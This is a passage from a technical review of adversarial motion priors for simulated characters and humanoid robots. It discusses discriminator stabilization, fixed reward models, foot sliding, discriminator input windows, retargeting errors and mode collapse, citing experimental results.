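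In some tasks, the best technique also depended on how the program normalized the inputs, as the calculation above would suggest for the gradient penalty. Orsini and colleagues warn that changing one setting while holding related ones fixed can lead to the wrong conclusion.

Discriminators needed more regularization with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained agent. Smaller discriminators and slower learning also worked better with human data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a network can more easily overfit to the quirks of a human's movements. On the two tasks with human data, the best loss was Xu and Denil's, which treats the policy's attempts as a mixture of good and bad. Two tasks are limited evidence, but motion capture poses a similar difficulty because a robot often can't match the recorded person exactly.

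None of the tasks used motion-capture clips of whole-body movement, and the task rewards did not measure naturalness, so a humanoid could score well by running fast with an unnatural gait. The study is good evidence about which discriminators help an agent learn a task, but weaker evidence about style.

### Training on older motion

AMP's buffer of the policy's older motion can damp oscillations. In the stride example, a discriminator trained only on the policy's current 75 cm strides may start to score 30 cm strides higher, because its training data no longer includes short strides labeled as the policy's. The policy could then return to short strides. With old motion in the buffer, the discriminator is still trained to give both lengths low scores.

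The buffer is also a plausible defense against exploitation. If a policy finds a strange movement that scores well and training later corrects the score, keeping examples of that movement in the buffer helps the correction last. Once they drop out, the correction may gradually fade.

Peng and colleagues did not test AMP without the buffer. Orsini and colleagues found that the largest buffers of agent motion worked best for training the discriminator. However, *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (Chen, Lew and colleagues, 2025) trained a controller for a Unitree G1 humanoid with a discriminator buffer of only 16,384 samples. That buffer held two rounds of experience, compared with about 24 in AMP. The controller worked on the real robot, so a large buffer is not always necessary, although the training also used several other stabilizers.

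### Changing the loss or the score

Another approach is to penalize large scores directly. This keeps the discriminator from becoming extremely confident, which can preserve some difference between the scores of bad and slightly better motion. Diwan and colleagues included a small score penalty, with a weight of 0.05, in their AMP baseline but did not report results without it.

The closest technique that Orsini and colleagues compared was an entropy bonus, which lowers the discriminator's loss when its predictions are less certain. It was less reliable than the techniques that act inside the network and, like using no regularization, worked much better with a very low learning rate. Discouraging confident predictions may not be enough if the network can still form sharp boundaries.

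Wasserstein losses remove the target scores. The discriminator is trained to maximize how far the reference motion's average score exceeds that of the policy's motion, subject to a limit on how steeply the score can change. Because of this limit, the score cannot drop straight to a floor just outside the data. The largest gap comes from a score that keeps falling with distance, so a 55 cm stride can score better than a 30 cm stride even when the discriminator easily distinguishes both from the reference motion. Li and colleagues cite *WASABI* (2023) and *HumanMimic* (2024) as using this approach to counter saturation.

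The drawback is that the scores are unbounded, so engineers have to rescale or limit them before using them as rewards. Without a limit, one mistaken score could outweigh many steps of good motion. AMP's formula caps the reward at 1 per step, however large the discriminator's error.

*Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023) uses a hinge loss, which pushes scores for reference motion up to at least +1 and scores for policy motion down to at most −1. Samples beyond those limits add no loss, so the hinge loss does not push the discriminator to become more confident about easy cases. The method also uses a gradient penalty and several discriminators at once.

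### Several discriminators

An ensemble averages the scores of several discriminators that start from different random weights. Each may memorize different details, so where one gives all motions equally low scores, another may still tell better from worse. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) introduced such an ensemble for character control, partly to keep rewards from vanishing early in training. Its discriminators share the layers that extract features from the motion and differ only in the later layers. Sharing saves computation, but the discriminators may then make some of the same errors.

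Chen and colleagues used this design on the G1, with 32 discriminators for the arms and another 32 for the rest of the body. The reward for each group is the average of its 32 scores, after limiting each score to between −1 and 1. If 31 discriminators in a group give the minimum score, the remaining score can still distinguish the better of two movements, although it has a weight of only 1/32 in the average.

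Chen and colleagues compared their controller with one trained using a discriminator that judged the whole body together. On motions absent from training, judging the arms and body separately halved the average position error of the head and hands, from 0.149 m to 0.075 m. In a second simulator with more realistic contact, it reduced the error from 0.525 m to 0.153 m and failures from 13% to 3%. They explain that people in the walking clips usually swing their arms, so a whole-body discriminator links walking with arm swinging, and the policy then fails when it has to carry a box. Judging the arms and body separately removes this link. The comparison does not isolate the effect of having 32 discriminators in each group.

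How a system combines its discriminators' scores can matter as much as how many discriminators it has. *PMP* (Bae, Won and colleagues, 2023) used separate discriminators for different body parts and multiplied their rewards so that the policy could not ignore any part. One of its walking tasks used eight discriminators. Suppose seven of them give a 50% probability that their body part's motion is real, and the eighth gives 1%. Under *PMP*'s reward formula, the total is about 69 times smaller than if all eight gave 50%. An average of the same eight rewards would fall by only about 12%.

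Bae and colleagues found that these vanishing rewards could halt training. To prevent this, they randomly substitute the motion of individual body parts, each with a probability of 10%, so that one part's poor motion doesn't hide progress in the others. Without this substitution, a character learning to walk with a hop failed to reproduce the details of the hopping. They show this comparison in pictures, without error figures.

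If the discriminators' rewards are averaged, a policy can neglect one arm and lose only that arm's share of the reward. Multiplying the rewards prevents this, but the policy may learn nothing until every part is at least passable. Neither method corrects an error that all the discriminators share, which is what eventually caused Xu and Denil's group of fixed reward networks to fail.

### Limiting what the discriminator can learn

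An information bottleneck limits how much information about each motion the discriminator can use. The variational discriminator bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2018, converts the input into a short code, adds random noise to it, and uses a penalty to limit how much information the code carries about the input. Fine details that identify a particular clip take up a lot of information, so the discriminator has to rely more on broad differences. The noisy codes for bad motion and reference motion then overlap, which makes them harder to separate perfectly.

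In the AMP paper, Peng and colleagues credit this bottleneck with much more realistic motion than earlier adversarial methods produced. The method that used it still needed a clock to synchronize the policy with a clip, so each policy could imitate only one motion. The bottleneck might keep the discriminator from using some tiny cues, but it could also discard a detail that viewers care about, such as a slight foot slide. A policy could then get that detail wrong without losing reward.

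### Replacing the discriminator with a fixed model

Diwan and colleagues' method, NEAR, first learns how close any motion is to the reference data, using only that data, and then trains the policy. This avoids training a discriminator against the policy.

The program adds random noise to reference transitions at 50 levels, from very heavy to almost none. A network learns to assign each noisy transition a number, which Diwan and colleagues call its energy, so that following its slope leads back toward the original transition. They define energy to be higher closer to the data and use it as the reward. In the stride example, heavy noise blurs the reference lengths into a broad hill of energy that reaches down to 30 cm. Light noise leaves a narrow hill around 60 to 70 cm.

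Training begins with a broad reward function, which gives even a clumsy policy a useful reward. When the average reward rises enough, training switches to a narrower function, and if the reward falls too far, it switches back. Diwan and colleagues compared this method with AMP on six motions, with five training runs for each method. The table gives the average pose error in meters and its variation across runs.

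| Motion | Reference clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin-kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

AMP had the lower error on four motions, NEAR was slightly ahead on running, and they tied on walking. NEAR did worst with single clips, which Diwan and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of learning a whole distribution from so little data. A discriminator only has to tell two sets of samples apart, which is easier. AMP therefore handled small datasets better here, even though a discriminator can memorize them.

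The measured smoothness of the body's travel was closer to the reference with NEAR than with AMP on four of the six motions. AMP was closer on the crane pose and the spin-kick. When Diwan and colleagues added a task reward for reaching a target, NEAR scored higher on the task while walking and running. AMP scored slightly higher when the character also had to punch the target.

The errors are averages over every clip in the dataset, so a perfect copy of one walking clip would still have some error against the other 73. They also come from the 20 episodes with the highest reward out of several thousand, so they don't reflect typical performance or failures.

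Even with a fixed energy function, NEAR's pose errors varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions. One reason may be that the policy's reward still changes during training. Each change of noise level switches the policy to a different reward function, and Diwan and colleagues report that the reward often drops suddenly at the lower noise levels. They also measure each reward against the policy's recent average, so the same movement can earn less as the policy improves. When they kept a single noise level throughout, walking and running were about as good, but the error on the crane pose rose from 0.94 m to 1.38 m.

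Their measurements do show that AMP's rewards are unstable in the sense they meant. They stopped updating an AMP policy, kept training its discriminator, and found that the rewards for the policy's motion still varied considerably, though less for policies that had trained longer. But NEAR's only clear improvement is a less variable reward, which does not by itself make the final motion more reliable.

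Score-matching motion priors (SMP), introduced by Mu and colleagues in 2025, also replace the discriminator with a model trained in advance. The model is a denoiser, which learns to predict the noise added to reference motion. During policy training, the program adds noise to the policy's motion and checks how well the denoiser predicts that noise. The policy earns more reward when the predictions are accurate, which should happen when its motion resembles the reference data. Because the denoiser never trains on a particular policy's motion, engineers can reuse it for new tasks.

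### Can a policy exploit a fixed model?

Retraining an adversarial discriminator makes its rewards unstable but also corrects its mistakes. A fixed model is not retrained, so any error in its scores remains throughout the policy's training, which lasted 60 to 100 million steps in NEAR's experiments.

NEAR has some protection that Xu and Denil's fixed reward networks lacked. Its network is trained on noisy samples well outside the reference data, and energy should fall with distance across that region. A body spinning on its back is therefore less likely to receive a high reward by accident, provided the heaviest noise reaches that far. Exploits close to the data are harder to rule out, such as holding a pose that the clip passes through or performing the motion slowly and with smaller movements.

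Some of NEAR's results are consistent with this. In the mummy walk, the pelvis moved at 0.33 m/s on average, compared with 0.73 m/s in the reference clip, and the speed varied so much between runs that some characters may barely have walked. In the left punch, it moved at 0.01 m/s instead of 0.16 m/s. These figures come from the episodes with the highest rewards. The policy could be exploiting the reward by moving slowly, but it could also have settled in a local optimum and never found the full motion.

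A fixed model makes it easier to check whether the reference clip or the slow motion earns more. An engineer can score both with the same model at the same noise level, before any adjustment for recent performance. With AMP, the answer may change a few rounds later. Diwan and colleagues do not report this comparison.

*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* adds a small trainable adapter to SMP's frozen denoiser. The adapter learns which reference motions suit the current task, such as turning when the target is behind the body, so the reward can change during training. But the adapter's main loss uses only reference motions, so it does not train the model to score an exploit lower. In the AMP version, the adapter also trains on the policy's motion, with a low target score. The adapter improved task performance with both priors, but a policy can perform a task well while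 exploiting the style reward.

Stabilizers for adversarial training have a milder form of the same trade-off. A discriminator that learns very slowly gives the policy a steadier reward but takes longer to correct a mistaken score. Spectral normalization and weight decay may reduce the number of sharp, accidental peaks in the score, which would leave the policy fewer exploits to find. The experiments above measured task performance and pose error, so they do not show how often this happens.

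Orsini and colleagues measured one exploit more directly. On tasks where falling ends the episode, an always-positive reward performed much better than the alternatives. When they added the explicit end state proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, which is not a stabilizer, the advantage disappeared. This suggests that much of the advantage had come from rewarding agents for staying upright.

Diwan and colleagues report another failure that affects both NEAR and AMP. When the data show a movement forward and backward equally often, such as an arm rising and falling along the same path, policies tend to settle into a local optimum. Each transition looks plausible in either direction, so a score based on two frames gives the policy little reason to finish the movement, even if the score is made smoother or steadier.

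## Motion features the discriminator does not see, and foot sliding

A smoother or steadier discriminator still cannot correct a fault that its inputs do not record. Two movements that produce the same inputs earn the same style reward, however different they look to a person and however long the discriminator trains. If an unrecorded fault also saves effort or makes the task easier, the faulty motion maximizes the total reward.

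The simulator's physics limits the damage because it also governs the quantities the discriminator does not measure. For example, a body can only speed up its pelvis by pushing against the ground, so measuring the pelvis's velocity indirectly constrains the total force on the feet. But this measurement does not determine how that force divides between the feet, or whether a foot slips as it pushes.

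### What AMP measures

Peng and colleagues give their discriminator four kinds of measurement for each of the two states in a transition:

- the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis
- the rotation of each joint
- the velocity of each joint
- the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis

They express these in a frame that moves with the pelvis, stays upright and faces the same way as the body. A walk north therefore scores the same as a walk east. They also leave out anything specific to the task, so the same kind of motion prior can serve several tasks.

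The list contains no contact forces, friction or joint torques, and nothing that indicates whether a foot is touching the ground. Ordinary motion capture does not record these quantities, so the reference clips have no values to compare. The list also omits pelvis height, so a clip in which the whole body hovers 5 cm above the floor produces the same measurements as one in which the feet touch it. Such hovering can appear in a badly fitted reference clip, although a simulated body cannot do it.

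### How a sliding foot appears in the measurements

A foot's velocity over the ground is the sum of three parts:

v_foot = v + ω × r + ṙ

Here v is the velocity of the pelvis, ω is the rate at which the body's frame turns, r is the foot's position relative to the pelvis, and ṙ is how fast that position changes within the frame. For a firmly planted foot, the sum is zero.

Suppose the body walks straight ahead at 1 m/s. A planted foot must then move backward relative to the pelvis at 1 m/s. If it moves backward at only 0.9 m/s, it slides forward along the floor at 0.1 m/s. At 30 states a second, the foot slides about 3.3 mm from one state to the next, and its position relative to the pelvis changes by 30 mm instead of 33.3 mm. When the body turns at 1 radian per second, the middle term adds 0.15 m/s for a foot 15 cm to the side of the pelvis.

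AMP's inputs therefore contain enough information to calculate the slide, but no single input shows it. A pelvis moving at 1 m/s instead of 0.9 m/s, for example, looks like a slightly faster walk. To detect the slide, the discriminator has to learn to combine the pelvis's velocity with the change in the foot's position. It also has to infer from the pose which foot is bearing weight, because a swinging foot is supposed to move quickly over the ground.

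The gradient penalty makes the discriminator less sensitive to such small differences. If the slide shifts the discriminator's inputs by 0.1, the style reward changes by only about 0.001 per step, according to the earlier two-point calculation. The true figure depends on how the program scales the inputs and on what the network learns from many examples. Still, a slight gain in task reward could easily outweigh a penalty of that size.

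How often AMP policies slide their feet is largely unknown. Peng and colleagues measure pose error relative to the pelvis, so a character can slide across the floor in the correct poses and still have zero error. *ADP* compares its own method with an AMP policy and reports falls, recovery times and velocity errors, but not foot speeds during contact.

Researchers who generate animation without physics measure sliding more often, but in different ways. The survey *Human Motion Generation* (2023) describes one method that counts a slide when the heel is near the ground and the heels of both feet exceed a set speed, and another that reports the percentage of frames with sliding. The survey finds no standard measure of physical plausibility, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

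### When the inputs are joint angles alone

Some recent systems give the discriminator much less information than AMP does. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains humanoids to dodge thrown balls, using 90 clips of people dodging. It uses four discriminators, one for each direction of escape, and each receives only the robot's joint positions in two consecutive frames.

A discriminator that sees only joint angles cannot detect foot sliding. A robot walking across a dry floor and one making the same leg movements on ice without moving forward have the same joint angles in every frame, so they earn the same style reward. Calculating foot velocity requires the motion of the pelvis, which joint angles do not provide.

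The dodging robots did not necessarily slide. On a floor with good grip, a walking motion of the legs usually carries the body forward without slipping, and Zhang and colleagues also penalize foot slip separately. They do not report how much the feet slipped. In training they varied the floor's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0, and near 0.1 some sliding would be hard for any policy to avoid.

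Adding more frames does not supply the missing information. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* gives its discriminator 20 joint positions at each of five time steps. The walker on ice would have the same joint positions as the walker on the dry floor at all five steps.

### Holding a pose instead of rolling

Information about a motion feature can also be present in the discriminator's inputs but too weak to be useful. This is probably why the character held a fixed pose instead of rolling. Its discriminator had no velocity inputs, but it still received two consecutive poses, from which joint velocities can be computed. Peng and colleagues found that this was not enough.

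The scale of the inputs is a likely explanation. Suppose a joint turns at 3 radians per second. Its angle changes by only 0.1 radians between two states a thirtieth of a second apart, so a frozen pose and a moving one differ by 0.1 in the position inputs but by 3 in a velocity input. With the gradient penalty, the two-point calculation gives a reward difference of about 0.001 per step for the position inputs and 0.47 for the velocity input. The velocity inputs add little new information, but they make the difference about 30 times larger. Inputs could be rescaled to a common range, but the change between consecutive poses would still be small compared with the full range of poses.

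For motions such as rolling, Peng and colleagues also turned off the rule that ends an episode when the body touches the ground. The character could therefore lie still until the episode ran out and collect style reward throughout.

A real roll would probably have earned more reward than the frozen pose, because it matches the data in every frame. But if the reward rises only slightly when the body starts to move, training pushes the policy only weakly away from the pose. Peng and colleagues found that the velocity inputs reduced the problem, and they consider them vital for consistent results on difficult skills.

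### How many frames the discriminator needs

A discriminator can detect more faults when it receives a longer window of frames. For example, a wrist might repeatedly move 1 cm forward in one frame and 1 cm back in the next. If the discriminator receives only positions from two frames, each pair shows a wrist moving at 0.3 m/s (at 30 frames per second), which is an ordinary speed. Three frames show the reversal, and five show that it repeats. AMP's velocity inputs partly make up for its short window, because they can show a change of direction between the two states.

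Detecting timing faults requires even longer windows. In ordinary walking, each foot stays on the ground for more than half a second. Five states sampled at 50 per second span only 0.08 seconds, so a discriminator given five states can evaluate how a foot lifts off but not whether it lifts off too early.

Several systems now use longer windows, but few test how window length affects the results. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026), a system for humanoid parkour, gives the discriminator short sequences so that it can capture how the motion develops. *Robust Motion In-betweening* (2021), an animation method that fills in movement between given poses, uses one discriminator with a 10-frame window and another with a 2-frame window. Its adversarial training helped reduce foot sliding and collapse toward an average motion. The method has no physics simulator, so the discriminator's output can correct the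 generated motion directly, as in image generation.

*ADP* gives the clearest comparison of window lengths. It trained a simulated Unitree G1 to walk and then pushed it in four directions, each time changing its velocity by 3 m/s. It varied only the number of time steps given to the discriminator.

| Time steps in the window | Pushes survived |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 49.2% |
| 8 | 91.4% |
| 16 | 33.6% |

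A single time step cannot show a foot landing or a force building up. The paper attributes the drop at 16 steps to the larger input and to timing differences between the full simulated robot and the reference motion, which came from a simplified model of the robot. Over a long window, even good motion drifts out of step with the reference, and the discriminator can use that drift to tell the two apart.

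The sharp peak at eight steps may depend on the other settings, which stayed the same throughout. A 16-step discriminator might need a different gradient penalty or reward weight. The test measured recovery from pushes, so it shows that a longer window helps with balance, but not how it affects jitter.

Longer windows also make it harder to join skills, because more of them include the change from one skill to the next. *SkillX* (2026), a humanoid soccer system with a separate discriminator for each skill, excludes from discriminator training any window that spans a change of command, because it mixes two skills and would be a misleading example of either.

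### Giving the discriminator contacts and forces

The most direct remedy is to add the missing features to the discriminator's input. *SkillX* gives its discriminators the contact state of each foot along with joint states, body positions and pelvis velocities. This should make sliding easier to detect, because the discriminator no longer has to infer which foot is planted. Contact state alone would not be enough, since a sliding foot is still touching the ground.

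The reference clips then need contact labels too. Programs often estimate these from the foot's height and speed, while a simulator can read contact directly from the forces. If the estimate counts only slow feet as in contact, a sliding foot is labeled "no contact" in a clip but "contact" in the simulator. The discriminator could then use this difference in labeling to tell clips from simulated motion, much as the robot-arm discriminator used the starting positions of the blocks.

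*ADP* avoids this problem by computing its reference motion. An optimizer plans walking, running and turning for a simplified robot, modeled as one rigid body with a force at each foot. The plans obey friction limits, and a foot can push only while it is in contact. The discriminator receives the velocity of the center of mass, the body's angular momentum and its rate of change, and the force and contact state of each foot. It also receives the commanded velocity and the robot's error in following it, because the right forces depend on the command.

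To fairly compare this with AMP, the researchers converted the same plans into full-body poses and trained an AMP policy on them. The table shows the results for the 3 m/s pushes, averaged over the four directions. Falls add a fixed penalty to the recovery time.

| Method | Pushes survived | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward without reference data | 5.5% | 10.52 s |
| Hand-written reward for matching the force and momentum data | 14.1% | 9.73 s |
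| AMP | 73.4% | 4.76 s |
| *ADP* | 91.4% | 2.48 s |

The second row shows that the extra measurements alone are not enough. That policy used the same features and data, but its discriminator was replaced by a formula that measured its distance from the average of each reference motion. It did far worse than the policy with a discriminator, and worse than AMP with its ordinary pose measurements.

When inputs were removed one at a time, success fell from 91.4% to 30.5% without the contact states, to 45.3% without angular momentum, and to 82.0% without the contact forces. An on-or-off contact signal for each foot therefore mattered more than the forces, which is encouraging for systems like *SkillX* that have no force data.

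The improvement may come partly from force and momentum measurements responding faster to a push. After a sideways push, they reached half of their peak deviation within 20 milliseconds, compared with 160 milliseconds for joint positions and velocities. A push changes the body's momentum immediately, whereas the joints take time to respond.

These results concern balance, but *ADP*'s inputs leave out other aspects of motion. They include the forces on the feet but not the feet's speed, so a foot that slides under plausible forces could still score well. They also omit joint angles. Two very different postures can have the same momentum and foot forces, so an awkward arm position may not lower the score. The paper acknowledges that the method does not enforce natural joint motion and suggests combining both kinds of measurement. Its comparison with AMP used computed motion, and a policy trained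 on good motion capture might have performed differently.

### Rewarding contacts and penalizing slip

Engineers can also leave the discriminator as it is and add a separate reward term for the missing feature. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, did this for a simulated parkour character trained with a tracking reward. Their contact term is

contact reward = (1/N) × Σ [ĉ c − (1 − ĉ) c]

where N is the number of body parts, c is 1 if a part is touching something and 0 if it is not, and ĉ is the same label in the reference clip. A part that touches when it should adds 1/N, and one that touches when it should not subtracts 1/N. A part that is not touching anything contributes zero, so a missed contact loses the bonus but brings no further penalty.

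For a character with 15 body parts, a correctly planted foot adds about 0.07 to the reward per step, while the other reward terms add at most 1 in total. A knee resting on a wall by mistake subtracts 0.07. Xu and colleagues labeled the contacts in their original recordings by hand and used the simulator to label later ones. They call matching the contacts vital for natural interaction with the terrain but do not report a comparison without the contact term.

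This reward discourages a character from leaning on the wrong body part, but it does not detect sliding. A foot that slides the length of a platform keeps the label 1, so it earns the full contact reward. Other terms in a tracking reward may penalize the slide, depending on which positions they compare. A later section examines what happens when those terms leave out a coordinate.

A slip penalty targets sliding directly. Zhang and colleagues subtract 10 times the square of a foot's horizontal speed whenever it is in contact. A slide of 0.1 m/s reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, which is 1% of the maximum style reward in their system. At 1 m/s the penalty is 10, equal to that maximum. Squaring the speed therefore penalizes fast slides heavily but barely discourages slow ones. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* uses a penalty proportional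 to speed, with a weight of 0.25, so a 0.1 m/s slide reduces the reward by 0.025, or 0.5% of the maximum style reward for walking.

Neither system's paper reports results without the slip penalty. The nearest comparison is from animation without physics, where *Real-time Controllable Motion Transition for Characters* (2022) added a foot-sliding penalty to an existing network that generates transitions between poses. The penalty reduced sliding somewhat, but it sometimes made the motion less smooth near the beginning and end of the transition.

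A slip penalty applies only during contact, so a policy could also reduce it by taking tiny hops. Or it could hardly move its feet. Some good motion, such as a dancer's glide, involves sliding, so the penalty may conflict with the reference clip. An engineer who adds a slip penalty still has to check how the policy avoids it.

Such additions bring back some of the manual work that style rewards were meant to replace. Zhang and colleagues list ten regularization terms alongside the style reward, including foot slip and foot clearance. Flores Alvarez and colleagues needed extra terms because their robot wears a costume with protective covers on its feet. A reward for keeping the feet flat stops the covers from striking the floor at damaging angles. Human motion capture contains no information about the covers, so a style reward could not have taught the robot to protect them.

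### When the reference motion slides

Retargeting can introduce foot sliding into the reference clips themselves. Suppose a person walks at 1.2 m/s, and a robot with legs two thirds as long copies the person's joint angles. Its planted foot moves backward relative to the pelvis at about 0.8 m/s. If the clip keeps the pelvis moving at the person's speed, the foot slides forward at about 0.4 m/s.

If a discriminator with AMP's inputs learns foot sliding from the reference clips, a policy that slides earns more style reward than one that walks properly, and a slip penalty would conflict with the style reward. A discriminator that receives only joint angles avoids this problem because it cannot detect sliding in the reference clips either.

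*PHUMA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such faults are. It used four methods to fit human motion to a Unitree G1 and counted the frames that met each of three standards: during contact, a foot had to be no more than 1 cm above the ground, no more than 1 cm below it, and moving horizontally at less than 0.1 m/s.

| Fitting method | Not floating | Not sunk into the ground | Not sliding |
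|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse kinematics | 55.6% | 47.8% | 59.7% |
| GMR | 14.7% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| SINK | 96.4% | 14.9% | 55.4% |
| PhySINK | 99.9% | 96.8% | 89.7% |

Inverse kinematics finds joint angles that place the robot's limbs where the person's were. GMR is a more carefully scaled version. It shifts the whole clip so that the lowest contact point rests on the ground, which prevents sinking but leaves the feet floating in most other frames. SINK first reshapes a model of the human body to match the robot's proportions. PhySINK, which Lee and colleagues propose, adds terms that keep the joints within their limits, keep planted feet at ground level and penalize the horizontal speed of those feet.

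The term for horizontal speed accounted for most of the reduction in sliding. Only 53.6% of frames passed that test before Lee and colleagues added it, and about 90% passed afterward. The match to the human pose barely changed, so in this case a faithful pose did not require the sliding.

They then trained tracking policies on a motion-capture collection fitted with each method and tested them on motions held out of training. A policy succeeded if it stayed within 0.15 m of the reference. The success rate was 52.8% with standard inverse kinematics, 61.7% with GMR, 76.2% with SINK and 79.5% with PhySINK. Matching the body's proportions helped much more than the physical corrections, which added 3.3 percentage points. PhySINK also did best when the test motions came from GMR, so its lead does not depend on testing with PhySINK references.

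Removing bad clips had a larger effect. Lee and colleagues started with 231 hours of motion, much of it estimated from internet videos, and cut it into four-second clips. They discarded clips with jerky movement, poor foot contact or a body that would topple. Training on the remaining 62 hours raised success on held-out motions from 50.6% to 87.0%. The foot-contact filter alone raised it to 82.9%, and removing that filter from the full set of filters reduced success more than removing any other.

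The researchers trained all of these policies with tracking rewards and measured tracking success, not sliding. The results show that cleaner references are easier to follow, but not how much an AMP policy would slide after training on the uncleaned clips. There is still strong reason to expect sliding when the discriminator's inputs include the motion of the pelvis.

Xu and colleagues clean their references in another way. They train a tracking policy to imitate flawed clips in a simulator, then use the simulated character's recorded motion as the new reference. When they trained their motion generator on uncorrected clips, 18.7% of its frames contained excessively abrupt movement, compared with 4.4% after one round of correction. Without correction, some characters changed direction in midair. Simulation rules out such impossible movements, but a simulated foot can still slide, and the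 contact reward used to train the tracking policy would not penalize the sliding.

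## Collapse onto a few reference clips

A policy can move without visible faults and still imitate only a few of the clips in its dataset. Researchers call this mode collapse. Better discriminator inputs do not prevent it, because each score still covers only a short stretch of motion, and no part of the reward measures whether the policy has performed every clip.

Repeating the same few clips indirectly lowers the policy's reward, because an ideal discriminator gives less reward for motion that the policy produces more often than it appears in the reference data. This reduction can be too small to change the policy's behavior.

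### The cost of only walking

Suppose half of the reference transitions show walking and half show running, with no overlap between them. A policy that only walks produces walking transitions twice as often as they appear in the data, so the ideal discriminator gives it a reward of 0.56 per step, compared with 0.75 for a policy that walks and runs equally. The table also lists the rewards for two mixtures in between.

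| Time spent walking | Reward per walking step | Reward per running step | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

AMP multiplies the style reward by 0.5, so the walk-only policy earns about 0.10 less weighted style reward per step than the balanced one. If constant walking raises the weighted task reward by more than that, the walk-only policy earns more total reward. This could easily happen in a task that always commands a speed of 1 m/s, because running so slowly is awkward.

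If the task does not favor walking, the walk-only policy has settled in a local optimum. A running step would earn close to 1.00, because the policy samples recently used to train the discriminator include no running. After weighting, that is 0.22 more than a walking step earns.

But the policy has to run to collect this reward, and its first attempts will probably end in falls. With AMP's discount of 1% per step, half a second of flawless running followed by a fall earns a total style reward of about 14 before weighting, while walking indefinitely earns about 56. AMP makes exploration easier by starting episodes from random frames of all the clips, so the body sometimes begins mid-run. The policy still has to learn to keep running before it earns more than it would by walking.

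A real discriminator may penalize collapse less than the ideal one. When the policy only walks, the ideal discriminator scores walking −0.33 and running 1. If the gradient penalty or slow learning flattens both scores toward 0, every step gets a reward of about 0.75, so the policy loses no reward by only walking.

### Documented cases

Peng and colleagues list mode collapse among AMP's limitations. They report that with a large, varied dataset, the policy tends to imitate a small subset of the behaviors and ignore others that might have suited the task better. They do not measure how often this happens or how many clips the policy drops.

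One of their experiments shows that a task can counteract this tendency. They trained a character on 56 clips of walking, jogging and running from eight people, and commanded it to move at speeds between 1 and 5 m/s. The character walked at about 1 m/s, jogged at about 2.5 m/s and ran at about 4.5 m/s. If it had only walked, it would have earned less task reward at high commanded speeds. The result does not show how many of the 56 clips the character drew on, because one example of each gait could have been enough.

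A tracking reward can cause collapse too. In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues let a policy imitate several clips at once by rewarding it for the best match:

imitation reward = max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)

Here r_j is the ordinary tracking reward for clip j. A perfect performance of any one clip earns the full reward, no matter how often the policy repeats it. With this formula, the walk-only and balanced policies would earn the same imitation reward, so even the indirect penalty for repetition disappears.

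The formula worked for five similar clips, one of walking straight ahead and four of turning. The researchers recorded which clip matched best over 20 seconds as the commanded direction varied. The character mostly matched the straight walk when the direction was constant and the turning clips when it changed. But when they mixed very different motions, such as a side-flip and a front-flip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them.

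The paper does not report which flip the policy kept, but the front-flip is much harder. When each clip had its own policy, the side-flip policy earned a normalized return of 0.805 out of 1 and the front-flip policy only 0.485. A policy that can choose either flip therefore has an incentive to drop the front-flip.

*DeepMimic* includes two methods that keep the policy from choosing which clip to imitate. In one, the policy receives a signal naming a clip and earns reward only for imitating that clip. The signal changes at random at the start of each motion cycle, so a policy that can perform only one flip earns little reward when the signal names another. One policy trained this way learned four flips and could perform them in any order.

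The other method trains a separate policy for each skill and then chooses among them. Each policy has an estimate of the reward it would earn from the body's current state, and the program favors policies with high estimates. For a set of eight skills, the researchers also had to forbid choosing the same skill twice in a row, because otherwise the character could have kept repeating one skill even though it had learned all eight.

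### Skill codes that an observer can recover

Later methods give the policy a hidden code, a short list of numbers meant to determine what the body does. *ASE* (2022) draws the code at random and gives it to the policy along with the body's state. The discriminator scores only whether the resulting motion looks like the dataset. A second network, the encoder, predicts the code from the motion, and the policy gets extra reward when the prediction is accurate.

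Suppose there are two codes and the extra reward is the logarithm of the probability that the encoder gives to the correct one. If both codes produce the same walk, the encoder can do no better than give each a probability of 0.5, and the extra reward is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If one code produces walking and the other running, the encoder can give the correct code a probability of 1 and the extra reward rises to 0, so collapsing onto one motion directly lowers the reward.

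However, the codes can be easy to tell apart without covering the dataset. One code could produce walking with the arms slightly forward, and the other walking with the arms slightly back. The encoder would separate them easily, and both might pass as walking. Juravsky, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in *PADL* that *ASE* can collapse this way, with its codes representing only some of the skills in the data.

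The designers also do not choose what each code means. In an early experiment, Juravsky and colleagues sampled codes from a trained *ASE* controller, recorded the motions and described them in words. The descriptions applied only to that controller, so retraining it would have meant repeating the work. *CALM* (2023), which Li and colleagues place in the same family, is meant to learn codes that people can use to direct a character.

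### Giving the discriminator the clip's code

Juravsky and colleagues tie each code to a particular clip. They first train an encoder to turn every clip into a code that lies close to the code for its written caption. During policy training, the program picks a clip and gives its code to both the policy and the discriminator. The discriminator then trains on three kinds of pair:

- transitions from the chosen clip with that clip's code, which should score high
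- the policy's transitions with the same code, which should score low
- transitions from other clips with the same code, which should also score low

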